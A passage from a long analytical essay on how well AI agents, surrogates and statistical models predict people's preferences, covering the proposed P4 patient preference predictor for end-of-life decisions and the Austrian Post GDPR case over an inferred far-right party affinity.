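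The corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed a social tariff (cheaper energy for people who struggle with their bills), so the researcher added this to the description. In a later scenario, the agent opposed a proposal with such a tariff, but the participant was neutral. Fell points out that people's views on unfamiliar subjects shift, so the later answers aren't a perfect standard either. Such a shift might explain this mismatch, but not why all the disagreements about car charging went the same way.

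### Instructions against past choices

Users can tell an assistant what they want or let it learn from what they choose. Ellis and Huang compared these methods in an experiment where 267 people chose between lotteries for real money. Each person made 13 choices, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. One agent received only the past choices and another only the written instructions. The researchers checked how often each agent matched the person's own choices on 13 new lotteries.

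The agent with past choices matched 74% of the time, and the one with instructions matched 71%. An agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so each kind of information helped only modestly. The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe their preferences. An agent using a description that Claude wrote from each person's choices matched 73% of the time.

People also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong.

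When a user's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both had to choose which to follow. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. So two assistants with identical information about a user could act differently because of how their developers trained them. Neither instructions nor past choices are the better guide for every user. The teacher's past refusals were misleading, so a written instruction to be kind in emergencies should have overridden them. But someone who writes that money doesn't matter and always picks the cheapest option gives the assistant good reason to doubt that instruction.

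People can also misjudge when they want an assistant's help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI draft, across 750 comparisons. They later ranked urgency as the most important factor on average, but it had almost no overall relationship with their choices. They were much more likely to want help with emails that took effort to write. A rule based on people's stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

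Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank, 2.06 and 2.18 out of 4. Urgency may also have made people want help more with some emails and less with others, and these effects could cancel out in an average. People were keener on help with urgent emails that were routine than with urgent ones that were new to them. The study supports checking stated preferences against behaviour, but a gain of 3.6 percentage points is too small to justify ignoring them.

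### Asking before acting

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users about them. Users thought the kinds they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. These ratings are opinions and don't show which failures people actually caught, and users can't report failures they missed altogether.

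A good result doesn't guarantee approval, either. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often felt regret when an agent overstepped its authority, even if the task succeeded. Users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reported, among other problems, that an agent followed a different process from the one they expected. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The teacher could overturn the refusal with a second email, but the student would already have read the first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that users may regain control only after an agent has begun or finished something consequential.

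Many people would rather make the final decision themselves. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 107 participants said they would prefer an AI advisor next time and 47 preferred a delegate that acted for them, although the delegate produced the highest overall gains. Some said they didn't trust AI or made better decisions on their own. This preference can be reasonable even if it costs money, since a person may value making the deal herself.

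Drafting keeps the person involved in a similar way. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people decided what their email replies would say by choosing AI suggestions, then mostly reordered, merged or shortened the text. A teacher working this way would have been very unlikely to refuse the extension by accident. But each email took a median of 6.9 minutes, including time for feedback, which would defeat the purpose of having an assistant while away.

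Asking the user only about doubtful cases is a compromise. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to delegate routine steps but wanted to make important decisions themselves, and they expected an agent to ask when several options were reasonable. Watching everything the agent did was a poor substitute for being asked. Supervision helped people avoid manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

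*Morae* (2025) presents an agent that pauses at such choices and tests it with ten blind and low-vision people. All ten preferred it to two agents that didn't pause in this way. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with it, compared with 3.9 and 2.6 with the others. One participant wanted the agent to state how confident it was in the options it offered. Another was comfortable letting it continue alone, but thought other people might want more pauses and suggested letting users set the level. That setting would be another self-report, and participants in the email study had misjudged when they wanted help. An assistant could start with the user's setting and ask less often about decisions that the user always approves. It should be slower to do so for requests like the student's, because a long run of approved refusals is weak evidence of what the user would want in a family emergency.

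## Patients who can no longer speak for themselves

Doctors can't consult an unconscious patient the way an assistant that is unsure about an email can consult its user. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but without any sign of awareness, and depends on tube feeding. S left no advance directive (written instructions about future treatment), and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

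### How well relatives guess

In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient must try to make the decision the patient would have made, even if they prefer a different one or think it would be better for the patient. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide if she were in her present condition but able to decide. The second is the moral claim that this decision is the right one. Evidence about the accuracy of predictions is relevant only to the first part. Someone who thinks the patient's parents should have a say of their own rejects the second, however well anyone can predict her wishes.

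Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want. Their follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains the usual method. Researchers gave patients imaginary scenarios, such as spending months in a coma on a breathing machine after a stroke, and asked which treatments they would want. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them.

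The average combines very different results for different conditions. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

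That later review also offers some evidence that talking can help. In one of its studies, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's wishes with them were markedly more accurate. In another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. A single casual chat may achieve less. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, cites earlier research suggesting that such chats only make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". If so, surrogates guess more often after these chats, but no more accurately.

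Earp and colleagues call the surrogates' accuracy only slightly better than chance. At 68%, it is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but when most patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the patient. In one scenario from a separate study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Their surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly, but answering "yes" every time would have got 195 right. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, was only .18.

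### A model of one patient

The first proposal for predicting patients' choices better than relatives do used surveys. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested in 2014 asking a large number of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and recording their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model, the patient preference predictor (PPP), would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose.

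Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4. It would be a language model that developers fine-tune on one patient, meaning that they train it further on text by or about her until its output reflects that text. They list several possible sources:

- her emails, blog posts and social media activity, her past treatment decisions, and transcripts of conversations with her doctors
- her answers, while she was well, to questions about hypothetical treatments
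- her choices in exercises that force trade-offs, for example between a longer life and a more independent one
- what her relatives and friends say about her, probably after she has lost capacity
- survey answers or health records from the wider population, which would shape the model before it learns about her

Developers could give a patient's medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on, say, her shopping history. She could also exclude sources, such as posts more than ten years old that no longer reflect who she is.

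The P4 would predict which treatment S would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how certain and strong these preferences are. It might give a high probability that she would want tube feeding, even if most women of her age and background would refuse it.

Earp and colleagues don't want the P4 to make the decision by itself. Where relatives have legal authority, they would decide how to use its prediction, and might feel less alone with a choice that many people find very distressing. Ideally the patient would have agreed beforehand to the system and its sources. If she hadn't, the hospital could ask her relatives for permission, use only public material, go ahead anyway or not use the system. Earp and colleagues don't choose among these options.

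Medical records may reflect patients' wishes less accurately than they seem to. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such records could learn what doctors wrote down and present it as what the patient wanted.

A patient would have a chance to object if the P4 drafted an advance directive while she was still well enough to edit it. Ballantyne and Style suggested this, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. People readily approve plausible accounts of themselves, so her signature wouldn't prove that the draft was accurate. The draft would still be better than a profile she never saw, because she could strike out a sentence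 that horrified her.

### Nobody has tested the full proposal

In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Four other projects have tested parts of the idea.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used machine learning on data from a representative Swiss survey, rather than a language model reading personal texts, to predict whether respondents would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had people in Singapore train an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* and on choices about kidney transplants in *Can AI Learn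 Patient Preferences?* (2026).

| Test | Whose choices | What the model knew | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 real people | Survey data, from demographics to personal preferences | Up to 70.6% |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 real people | Preferences they had just entered | 86.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 28 other choices by the same patient | About 70% |
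| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | One to five other choices by the same patient | 75.5% to 80.0% |

The Swiss test is the most informative about relatives, because the researchers compared the models with the participants' own partners. All three models did better than the partners, including one that used only demographic data. But even the best model was right about only 70.6% of participants. As with the stroke drug, how impressive that figure is depends on how many participants gave the same answer.

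Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients simulated from real patients' answers. In the kidney test, a statistical model generated the patients' choices by weighing how long a kidney would work well, how long it would work poorly and how soon it would be available. GPT-4 therefore had to recover a formula's pattern, which is probably easier than predicting a frightened person's choices. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, and four more raised that only to 80%, so much of its success may have come from predicting what nearly all patients want, such as a kidney that works well for longer. In the cancer test, where guessing would give 50%, it was right only 53% of the time with five sample choices and 64% with ten.

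Sim and colleagues came closest to the P4, because they used a language model and real people. NUS Medicine, the medical school in Singapore where some of the P4's developers work, quotes the 86.7% on its P4 project page as the result of an early prototype. If all 15 participants judged all five scenarios, that is 65 agreements out of 75. But the agent worked from preferences users had entered in the same session, not from years of emails. The scenarios also ranged from a treatable infection to only weeks to live. Many people would accept resuscitation in the first case and refuse it in the last, so an agent with no information about its user might also have done fairly well. Sim and colleagues didn't have relatives make the same predictions for comparison.

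None of these tests could check a prediction against the wishes of someone who had lost capacity. If S's doctors stop feeding her, she will die and nobody can ask her. If she somehow recovered, the experience might have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relatives and predictors on hypothetical scenarios, and also studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could give a model only older material about these people and compare its predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity. This would be closer to the real situation than asking healthy volunteers to imagine a coma.

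### Deciding from other people's wishes

Some objections would apply even to a very accurate predictor. According to Earp and colleagues, the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than a correct prediction from population data. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of young married women would refuse tube feeding in S's condition. The figure would be 70% whether S herself would have refused it or wanted it. Similarly, if 70% of the people at a concert got in without paying, the organisers could fine any one of them and probably be right, but they would have no evidence about that person. If the figure were 95%, they would be wrong less often but would still have none.

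Earp and colleagues draw on a reply by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who argue that the law in many places already puts the patient's own wishes ahead of any independent claim by the family. Relying on relatives who guess wrong therefore doesn't obviously respect her autonomy more than using a predictor does. If the patient wanted her family involved, a predictor can advise them instead of replacing them. Jardas and colleagues also argue that predictors would help most when there is no other way to learn what the patient wanted, for instance because she has no relatives. The reply is most convincing for such a patient, since the choice is between weak evidence about her wishes and none. It is less convincing when a friend remembers what she said last month and the hospital prefers the survey.

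The P4 is meant to avoid the objection because it relies on S's emails, which would have been different if S had been different. But a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text by other people. Starke and Jox warn that even after fine-tuning it could fall back on the most common view in that text. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can fix by adjusting the training. Researchers could check by giving the model a stranger's emails under S's name. If its prediction about her feeding stayed the same, and the same happened with most other patients, the model would be predicting what people in general want and only imitating each patient's style.

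Such a fallback would be particularly harmful for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A model could learn this pattern without having any information about which reason applies to a given patient. It might then predict that a Black woman would want every treatment, when she lacked an order only because she had never trusted a hospital enough to sign one.

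### When the reason matters

John's strongest version of the objection allows only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient herself would have considered. Other critics add that a machine can't appreciate reasons at all. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If Grandpa has said that he doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect his wish without knowing why he chose 25%. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

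This reply works if Grandpa has already spoken about the situation he is in. It works less well if he never discussed it, because how far his wish extends then depends on his reason for it. Suppose a man said "no ventilators" after watching his brother spend months on one. He now has pneumonia and would need a ventilator for about three days. If he dreaded a slow death, he would probably accept the ventilator, but if he couldn't bear the thought of a tube in his throat, he would refuse. As with the kidney decisions, a model can be right about the familiar cases and still have the wrong reason for the new one.

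Earp and colleagues suggest that the P4 could offer reasons for people to examine. In their example, it cites a 1990 email from a patient called John to a friend whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he wouldn't want doctors to prolong his life in that condition. His family could read the email and decide how much it counts after all these years. The email is useful evidence whether or not it influenced the prediction. A system that found such emails and showed them to the family, without predicting anything, would provide much of the same benefit. It would also avoid another danger that Earp and colleagues acknowledge, which is that language models write just as confidently when they have little information.

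### Three ways to be wrong

Ruth, an invented patient, wrote in 2016 that she would never want a feeding tube. She later became disabled, needed help with most things and found that she still enjoyed her life. In 2025 she told her daughter, "If it comes to it, you decide." A stroke has now left her unable to communicate, and her daughter is inclined to refuse the tube. The P4 predicts that Ruth would accept it.

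The prediction contradicts Ruth's 2016 statement, but it may match what she would probably choose today. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor that reproduced old statements perfectly would miss such changes, as would a relative who remembered those statements well. "What she would choose today" could mean what Ruth would have chosen just before the stroke if she could have judged her present condition, or what she now shows by smiling or pulling at the tube. Earp and colleagues want doctors to look for such signs, both as clues to her earlier wishes and because they may matter in themselves. The imagined Ruth raises the same problem as other idealised versions of a person, because somebody else has to decide what she knows and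 how she feels.

Ruth also expressed a wish about who should decide. The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects to preference predictors because, he argues, many people care how others work out their preferences as well as which treatment they get. If the hospital overrules Ruth's daughter because the P4 is more accurate, it may give Ruth the treatment she would have chosen but still go against her wish about who should decide.

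Accuracy still matters even though the daughter has the authority to decide. Ruth presumably chose her daughter because she trusted her to care about what Ruth wanted, so the daughter has good reason to consider the P4's prediction and the 2016 statement before deciding. The hospital could reasonably ask her to explain a refusal that seems to conflict with her mother's recent life. But if Ruth meant "you decide" literally, a disagreement with the P4 isn't enough reason to take the decision away from her daughter.

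### What patients and relatives say they want

Surveys differ widely on how many people would agree with Ruth. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 53.7% of patients preferred to have surrogates decide for them. The 95% interval ran from 17% to 90%, because one study reported 2% and the other three reported more than 57%. Without the outlier, the estimate was 71%.

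Earp and colleagues cite a much lower figure from Jardas and colleagues, who found that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. The two results may be compatible. A patient can want her husband to decide because she assumes he knows her wishes, then change her mind on hearing about the error rate. She can also want an accurate decision above all and still want him to make it. A fair question would include the error rates of both surrogates and models, since the best Swiss model was also wrong nearly 30% of the time.

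Relatives seem to like tools that predict a patient's preferences, as long as the relatives keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests instead of trying to work out what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. That view conflicts with substituted judgment, under which relatives have authority only because they are supposed to speak for the patient.

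These surveys mostly concern relatives or population-based predictors. In 2024, Earp and colleagues knew of no evidence about whether patients would want a P4 instead of their relatives or alongside them. While a patient is well, her doctor could ask whether to follow her husband's judgment or a predictor's if the two differed. The comparison with relatives hardly applies to people who have no one they would trust to decide for them, and six of the 15 participants in the study by Sim and colleagues couldn't name anyone.

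### Why the two kinds of mistake have different costs

All these accuracy figures treat a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally bad, but they are not equally bad for S. If the P4 wrongly predicts that she would refuse tube feeding and her doctors stop it, she will die when she wanted to live. If it wrongly predicts that she would accept, they will keep her alive in a state she would have hated. They can still reverse the second mistake if new evidence of her wishes turns up, such as an old letter, but they can't undo the months she has already spent on the tube.

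Suppose wrongly stopping is four times as bad as wrongly continuing. The doctors should then continue if

chance that she wants feeding × 4 > chance that she doesn't × 1

If wrongly stopping feeding is four times as bad as wrongly continuing, the doctors should continue feeding S whenever the chance that she wants it is above 20%. A P4 that is 70% confident that S would refuse leaves a 30% chance that she wouldn't. The expected harm of stopping is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the expected harm of continuing is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the doctors should continue even though the P4 predicts that she would refuse.

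The figure of four is invented, and S might have chosen a very different number. If S had thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and the doctors should stop. According to the paper on very old patients in intensive care, a majority of seriously ill patients in one study said that needing a feeding tube or a breathing tube to live would be as bad as death or worse. Treating whenever in doubt therefore isn't neutral either, since it would impose years of unwanted treatment on people who felt that way. To set the threshold, the doctors would need to know how strongly S felt about each outcome. The P4 should predict this too, but none of the four tests shows how well a model can do it.

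The harm from each kind of error also affects which predictor a hospital should prefer. Two predictors could each be wrong for 30 of 100 patients, making both 70% accurate, but the first might wrongly predict refusal for 25 patients and acceptance for five, while the second does the reverse. With the same weights, the first would cause 105 units of harm (25 × 4 + 5) and the second 45 (5 × 4 + 25).

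Relatives may lean towards giving unwanted treatment, because that mistake is less final than wrongly withholding it. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members selected prolonging life as a priority, against 37.2% of patients, while patients more often wanted to avoid being a burden. A hospital's finances could bias a predictor towards refusal, because a patient who refuses treatment usually costs less. Some of the experienced surrogates worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minority groups. A single accuracy figure couldn't settle either worry, so developers would have to publish how often their system wrongly predicts refusal and how often it wrongly predicts acceptance, separately for each group of patients.

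## A political affinity the person rejected: the Austrian Post case

A company that classifies people for advertisers doesn't need to be right about any one of them, and those people rarely see their classification. In 2019 an Austrian lawyer found out that Austrian Post (Österreichische Post), the country's main postal company, had rated his affinity with the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) as "high". He sued, and part of the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as *UI v Österreichische Post*.

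### How the company arrived at "high"

Austria's Supreme Court set out the facts in OGH (2021), its ruling on one part of his claim. Austrian Post had traded in addresses for ten years so that its customers could target their advertising. From 2017 it also estimated the party affinities of the whole Austrian population, in four steps:

1. Polling institutes ran anonymous surveys that asked about people's interest in election advertising.
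2. The company combined the answers with election statistics.
3. An algorithm used the results to define target groups by social and demographic characteristics. Most groups contained more than a hundred people.
4. The company placed individuals in one or more groups by address, age, sex and similar facts, and stored the resulting ratings under their names.

This was statistical extrapolation. It involved no language model and didn't draw on anything the lawyer had written.

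The company sold such data to two political parties and an organisation close to a party. It left out anyone on the Robinson list, a register of people who don't want advertising. The lawyer was on that list, so nobody outside the company received his ratings. After press reports in January 2019, he asked the company what data it held on him. Its answer took almost three months and showed that it had rated him "very low" as a target for advertising by the conservative ÖVP and the liberal Neos, "low" for the Greens and "high" for the FPÖ.

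The lawyer wanted the company to stop processing such data, delete it and pay him €1,000. He said he had no sympathy for far-right parties, and he called the rating insulting, shameful and damaging to his reputation. The courts accepted that he was annoyed to learn that the company stored data on his party affinity at all, and that the "high" rating also angered and offended him. They found no other lasting emotional effect. If Austrian Post had correctly given him a "high" for a party he liked, he could still have complained that it stored the data, but not that the rating offended him.

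### Why a wrong guess still counts as data about him

Austrian Post argued that the ratings weren't information about the lawyer, because they were probabilities calculated for marketing groups and revealed no more about his politics than an election analysis would. The OGH disagreed. Assigning the residents of a street to a spending class describes each of them, unlike a report that sick leave has risen across a large company. Because Austrian Post had attached a rating to the lawyer himself, the court held that the rating was personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, whether or not it was true.

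Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process certain sensitive data, including data that reveal political opinions, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. The company argued that a guess based on age and address can't reveal an opinion. The OGH held that Article 9 covers presumed opinions as well as real ones, because the ban exists partly to protect people from discrimination. Someone can lose a job if an employer wrongly believes that he supports a party.

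The Court of Justice has since reasoned similarly. In case C-184/20 (2022), it held that publishing the name of a Lithuanian official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation by inference, and that Article 9 applied. In case C-252/21 (2023), which concerned Meta's collection of data about visits to other websites and apps, it held that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

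So a company can't avoid these rules by making an inaccurate profile. But the ban in Article 9 covers only certain kinds of data. A score for tradition might reveal someone's religious beliefs and fall under the ban, while a score for achievement probably wouldn't. The ordinary rules of the GDPR would still cover the achievement score, but they often allow processing without consent.

### Whether being offended deserves compensation

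The GDPR entitles people to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress, as well as for financial loss. The lower Austrian courts ordered the company to stop but refused to award the €1,000, because they considered the lawyer's feelings not serious enough to count as damage. The OGH upheld the order in April 2021 and asked the Court of Justice about the compensation claim.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-300/21, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), sets out three conditions for compensation: the company infringed the GDPR, the person suffered damage, and the infringement caused the damage. National courts cannot require the damage to reach a threshold of seriousness, because the GDPR contains no such threshold and the Court of Justice feared that different judges would set it at different levels. National law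 determines the amount of compensation, which must cover the damage fully and effectively.

Austrian judges had already reached different results in similar disputes. A regional court awarded another lawyer €800 over his party affinity data, according to 2B Advice's *Austrian Post ordered to pay damages after data scandal*, but lecture slides by Janisch (2023) show that the appeal court in Innsbruck decided otherwise in 2020. The lawyer ended up worse off than a man in a 2021 case, also described in the slides, who was "massively annoyed" because a company hadn't properly told him what data it held about him. The OGH upheld €500 for that man.

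The 2023 judgment removed the threshold but left open what counts as damage. Burtscher (2024) noted that the Court of Justice required proof of a disadvantage but didn't require it to be noticeable, and that a German court had since had to ask whether negative feelings were enough. The Court of Justice answered in September 2025 in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), a case about a bank that had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. It held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count, provided that the person proves them and their negative consequences.

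On this reading, the lawyer had a plausible claim. The OGH had found the processing unlawful, and the courts had accepted that the rating made him angry. His claim was weaker in that his ratings had stayed inside the company, whereas the bank's message had reached somebody who knew the applicant in that case. The Court of Justice left the Austrian courts to decide whether he should receive anything.

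*Quirin Privatbank* also undermined part of the reasoning behind the order to stop. The OGH had thought it obvious that the GDPR itself allows people to demand such orders, so it didn't refer the question to the Court of Justice. But that court held that the GDPR provides no such preventive remedy, although national law may.

### Seven years of proceedings over the fine

In a separate proceeding, the Austrian data protection authority banned the practice in February 2019 and ordered the company to delete the data. According to Wiener Zeitung's *Datenschutzverstöße bei der Post*, the company insisted that it had only made extrapolations and had not recorded anyone's party membership. It appealed, and Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH, dismissed the appeal in December 2021.

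The authority also imposed a fine of €18 million. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court reduced it to €16 million but confirmed most of the violations. The court also found it unlawful for the company to count how many parcels people received and to use their mail-forwarding orders to estimate how likely they were to move house. People give the post office a forwarding address so that their mail reaches them, and have no reason to expect it to be used for marketing.

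The case then went back to the highest administrative court. In its June 2026 ruling (VwGH, 2026), the court noted that the company's data protection staff had reviewed the ratings beforehand and wrongly decided that they weren't personal data, so they never asked whether the ratings were sensitive. The court still considered the company grossly negligent, but counted the review in the company's favour when setting the fine. Holzhofer's (2026) fines database, in *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft*, gives the final amount as €13 million.

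Heise's *Millionenstrafe für österreichische Post wegen Datenschacher* (2026) reports that the company estimated and sold the political leanings of 2.2 million people. The fine comes to about €6 per person. If each had won the €1,000 the lawyer wanted, the company would have owed €2.2 billion. That total may help explain why the lower courts wanted a threshold, but comparing it with the fine also shows how little a company can pay for misdescribing people if almost none of them sue.

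### What was false about the rating

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of the 100 people in the lawyer's group were interested in FPÖ advertising, compared with 15 in an average group. A "high" rating would describe the group fairly, since interest was twice the average. But 70 of its members would have no such interest and, as with the simulated respondents, the lawyer could be one of them without making the statistic wrong.

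The probability also depends on which facts the company uses. Suppose that ten people in the group have degrees and only one of them is interested in the advertising, compared with 29 of the other 90. The lawyer's probability is 30% if the company ignores education and 10% if it doesn't. Both figures are correct for the people they describe, so he has no single correct probability, and the company's choice of facts determines whether it rates him "high" or "low".

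The word "high" made things worse because it didn't show how large the probability was or what the company was comparing it with. A statement that 30 in 100 people of his age and neighbourhood were interested in a party's leaflets would probably have bothered him less than "high" in the same row as the party's name. A party that buys addresses loses this information too, because it has to either target him or leave him out.

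The rating was doubtful even as a guide to advertising. The row listed him as a possible target for FPÖ advertising, but he had joined a register to avoid advertising. His decision to join was better evidence of how he would receive a leaflet than his age was. The company used the register to decide whose data to sell, but it kept the rating.

### What the right to correction offers

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own.

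These rights work well for a misspelled name. With an inference, a company can answer that the record is accurate because its algorithm really did produce "high". The Court of Justice accepted something similar about exams in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). An exam script is personal data, but the candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because they accurately record what he knew that day. The comparison doesn't fully help Austrian Post, because an exam script is meant to show how the candidate did, whereas parties were meant to use the rating to decide whom to contact. For that purpose, it matters whether the lawyer was interested, not whether the company calculated the rating correctly.

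A person's account of himself can prevail over an official record. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), Hungary had recognised a transgender man as a refugee but registered him as female. The Court of Justice held that the authority had to correct the entry. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but could not require surgery. It is less clear what evidence someone could offer about his politics, since voting is secret and a party membership card would reveal far more than Austrian Post's guess did.

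The main weakness of correction here is that, to replace "high" with the truth, the lawyer would have had to tell an advertising company which party he actually supported. If he had also agreed to the sale, the company would then have had a better profile to sell. For someone who doesn't want to be profiled at all, two other remedies are better because they avoid this problem. One is deletion, and the other is Article 21, which lets people object to direct marketing at any time and requires the company to stop.

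To use these rights, a person also has to know that the profile exists and who has it. In January 2023, in another case against Austrian Post (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held that people generally have a right to know the actual recipients of their data. Without that information, someone could get a rating corrected at the company that made it while its buyers kept the old one.

### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

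Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that EU law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, protected much less than the data people hand over. They cite *Nowak* and an earlier judgment on residence permits, in which the Court of Justice held that a legal analysis of someone's application was not itself personal data. In their reading, the court uses data protection law to check what goes into an assessment and leaves the quality of the assessment to other laws. Many private companies make assessments that no other law covers.

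"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right for high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but still used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the intended purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Once the inference was drawn, the person could challenge it as unreasonable.

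Austrian Post would have had trouble with these questions. A party affinity is clearly relevant to election advertising, but the company would have had to defend using people's age and address to guess their politics. It would also have had to show how often its "high" ratings were right about individuals. If 30% were right, it would have had to say so before selling the data.

One objection is that companies could satisfy such a test by profiling people more thoroughly. A model that read the lawyer's emails might identify his party 95% of the time, which would make it more reliable but more invasive. Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer that reliability is only one of their requirements, and that emails may be an unacceptable basis for the inference. But regulators would have to decide which sources are acceptable, and people disagree about this much more than about error rates. The ban in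 Article 9 helped the lawyer more than a test of reasonableness would have, because he didn't have to prove the company wrong about him. The proposal would help more with inferences outside Article 9, such as how much somebody cares about success.

Part of the proposal has since gained some support. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to challenge the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. But this right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing who gets a leaflet usually has no such effect.

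### Whether a false label can wrong someone it doesn't harm

Charles Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) gives a reason to take the lawyer's anger seriously. He argues that people form their identities partly through how others see them. If society sees them in a demeaning way, they can come to accept that view of themselves and suffer real damage. On this view, people need recognition, and giving it is more than a courtesy others owe them.

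Taylor was writing mainly about groups such as women, colonised peoples and cultural minorities, who had seen such pictures of themselves for generations. One row in a marketing table is a much weaker case. The lawyer didn't start to think of himself as an FPÖ supporter. The label also isn't demeaning in itself, since the FPÖ won the most votes in Austria's 2024 election and many of its voters would be happy with a "high". The label insulted him because it contradicted what he stood for. Taylor's argument applies better to someone who accepts a false profile, as the historian might have done with her 2 for nature.

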